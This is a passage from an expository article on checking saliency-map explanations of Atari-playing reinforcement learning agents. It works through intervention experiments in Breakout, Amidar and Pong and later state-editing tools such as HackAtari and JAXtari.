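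The third step is needed because equal scores can have different causes, as they do at A and B in the toy policy. The table shows how to interpret a map that is bright around the tunnel in the original state and dim around it in the mirrored one.

| Filling in the tunnel changes the scores in the original | Filling in the tunnel changes the scores in the mirror image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
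| yes | yes | The saliency method missed the tunnel in the mirror image |
| yes | no | The policy treats the states differently, and both maps are right |
| no | no | Something else made the area bright, or the method is wrong in the original |
| no | yes | The saliency method is wrong in both states |

Further edits can resolve the ambiguity in the third row. If removing a brick next to the tunnel or moving the ball away from it changes the scores, the area mattered and the human interpretation was wrong. If no edit in the area has any effect, the saliency method was probably wrong.

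Filling in a tunnel also produces an unusually complete wall for that stage of the game. A comparison edit that adds the same number of bricks elsewhere would show whether the agent reacts to the loss of the tunnel or to any unfamiliar wall. Because aiming takes many steps, the researcher should also let the agent play on from each version and count how often the ball enters the tunnel. Getting the action scores takes little compute, since 1,000 recorded states need only 4,000 queries, not counting the comparison edits.

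Beylier and colleagues also combined saliency with a test of behaviour in Breakout, though they changed the bricks' colour instead of their position. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In the fully trained agents, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, and about 20% with A2C and PPO, which learn the policy directly. Recolouring the bricks cut the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents almost to zero but hardly affected the A2C and PPO agents. As a control, the researchers changed a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it, and found no measurable effect on any group.

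Here, saliency correctly predicted which agents would fail. The result also raises a doubt about the tunnel claim, since Atrey and colleagues used A2C. If their Breakout agent also made little use of the bricks, it was probably not aiming at tunnels. This is only a hint, though, because the agent may have recognised bricks of any colour, and the two studies trained their agents separately.

Beylier and colleagues also tested whether an agent's preference depended on an object's appearance. They trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls, then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents usually went for the ball with higher saliency. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preference, so they were not simply following a colour.

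### The score in Amidar: similar maps, different behaviour

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board and so follows similar paths in each game. The claim is plausible because Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could learn which move to make at each score.

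They edited the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. All four edits changed the agent's cumulative reward over time, usually because the agent died earlier. The agent did particularly badly when the the displayed score jumped around. But the saliency on the score changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for each edit.

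| Edit to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Set to 3,000, then lowered at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

In Amidar, the agent's behaviour changed but the saliency maps stayed similar, unlike in Breakout, where the map changed and the behaviour was unknown. The Amidar maps would score well for stability, so a reader who relied on that score would wrongly expect the agent to play as before.

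In the toy policy, if y changes from 2 to −2 at A = (1, 2), the score falls from 2 to −2, and the agent moves left instead of right. The gradient changes from (2, 1) to (−2, 1). A heat map that shows only the size of each influence has the values 2 and 1 in both states, so it looks the same even though the action has changed.

The Amidar maps still correctly suggested that the displayed score mattered to the agent, since editing it changed the agent's play. The feature-set explanation "the score matters" therefore held after the edits. But the maps could not show what the agent would do at a different score, and Atrey and colleagues make this point when they describe behaviour as "underdetermined by salience".

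The correlations are weak evidence. The paper's text calls the object-saliency results statistically insignificant for all but one of the four edits, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, but successive steps are closely related, so the true significance is unknown. The size of the correlations is more informative. Even the largest for object saliency, 0.274, means that changes in saliency account for only about 7.5% of the variation in the changes in reward.

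Early deaths complicate the comparison further. When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues kept its last reward for the remaining steps and set its saliency to zero. A death therefore changes both measures, which can produce a correlation even if the maps were identical while the agent was alive. The runs also diverge after the first different move, so later comparisons are between different board positions as well as different scores.

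A cleaner test would be to take single states from normal play, change only the displayed score, and compare the action scores and maps before the agent moves. If the preferred action changed while the map stayed the same, an early death or a different position could not explain the change in action.

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They first measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play. Then they moved salient enemies nearer or farther and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation in the table means closer enemies were brighter.

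| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, normal play | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Moving an enemy had almost no effect on object saliency. The figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 in normal play is probably a misprint for about −0.030, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35.

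The paper reports no correlation between enemy distance and saliency for perturbation maps either, but its appendix contradicts this. In normal play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer, with tiny p-values, so the people watching the maps had noticed a real pattern. It mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, although a weak effect remained for enemy 1. This makes perturbation saliency the paper's best example of why intervention matters.

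The Jacobian results for moved enemies are unusable. The appendix gives zero for every slope, correlation and p-value, but a correlation of exactly zero would have a p-value of 1. The saliency may never have varied, which would leave the correlation undefined.

If an edit moves an enemy closer and the agent turns away, but the enemy's saliency stays the same, the saliency method has missed something that affects the agent's behaviour. If both the agent's behaviour and the saliency stay the same, the maps may correctly show that distance doesn't matter to the agent, and the human interpretation was wrong. An agent could plausibly ignore distance in Amidar. Witty and colleagues describe enemies that follow a fixed timetable, so an agent could avoid them by memorising a safe route without reacting to their positions. Recording the agent's next few moves after each edit would show which explanation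 is correct.

### Replications and later state-editing tests

The three case studies cover two games and one training algorithm with default settings, and the paper doesn't report results from several separately trained agents. The results therefore show that plausible readings of saliency maps can fail, but not how often. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary because they were studying the method of testing. Similar features can matter in one game and not in another. Editing the displayed score changed the A2C agent's reward in Amidar, but Beylier and colleagues found no effect from altering the score display in Breakout with any of their four algorithms.

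No replication of the case studies appears to have been published. Later researchers have mostly edited games to test the agents instead of the explanations. *HackAtari* (2024) changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory while they run. It introduced 50 variations on 16 games and has since grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test trained agents on changes that people should find easy.

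Their main example, from earlier research on Pong, supports the view that people generalise too far from a saliency map. The computer opponent is programmed to follow the ball up and down, and the agent uses the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. Hiding the opponent or changing its movements makes the agent play worse. Saliency maps for Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer might conclude that the agent watches everything relevant. The maps correctly include the opponent's paddle but do not show what the agent uses it for.

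Blüml and colleagues also compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. People did better on 13 of the variations than on the original games. IMPALA, the deep learning algorithm that coped best, lost more than half its performance on ten variations. Trained policies therefore often respond badly to edits that people handle easily, and an explanation that assumes the agent has human-like reasons is likely to fail under the same edits. But these scores cover whole episodes, so they don't show the states in which the agent's reasons changed.

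Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address the possibility that the saliency method is wrong. They argue that nobody can verify a saliency map for a trained network because the true reasons for the network's choices are unknown. They propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself, whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the console in software so that gradients can pass through it, and its memory and screen output matched those of a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. A researcher can use an explanation method to identify which byte of memory produced a certain pixel, then check the result against the real mechanism. However, the gradients are approximations, and a method that works on a console's circuits may still fail on a neural network.

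Researchers now have better tools for repeating the tests on agents. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that a researcher can move or hide an object between two steps, and can change things that HackAtari can't, such as the ladder positions in Kangaroo. Their own tests again measure how much an agent's total reward changes. Agents trained on the original games can't be transferred directly because even small differences between simulators disrupt them, but training a new agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. A researcher could therefore train several agents per game with different algorithms, edit the same states for each, and record the actions, action scores and saliency maps together.
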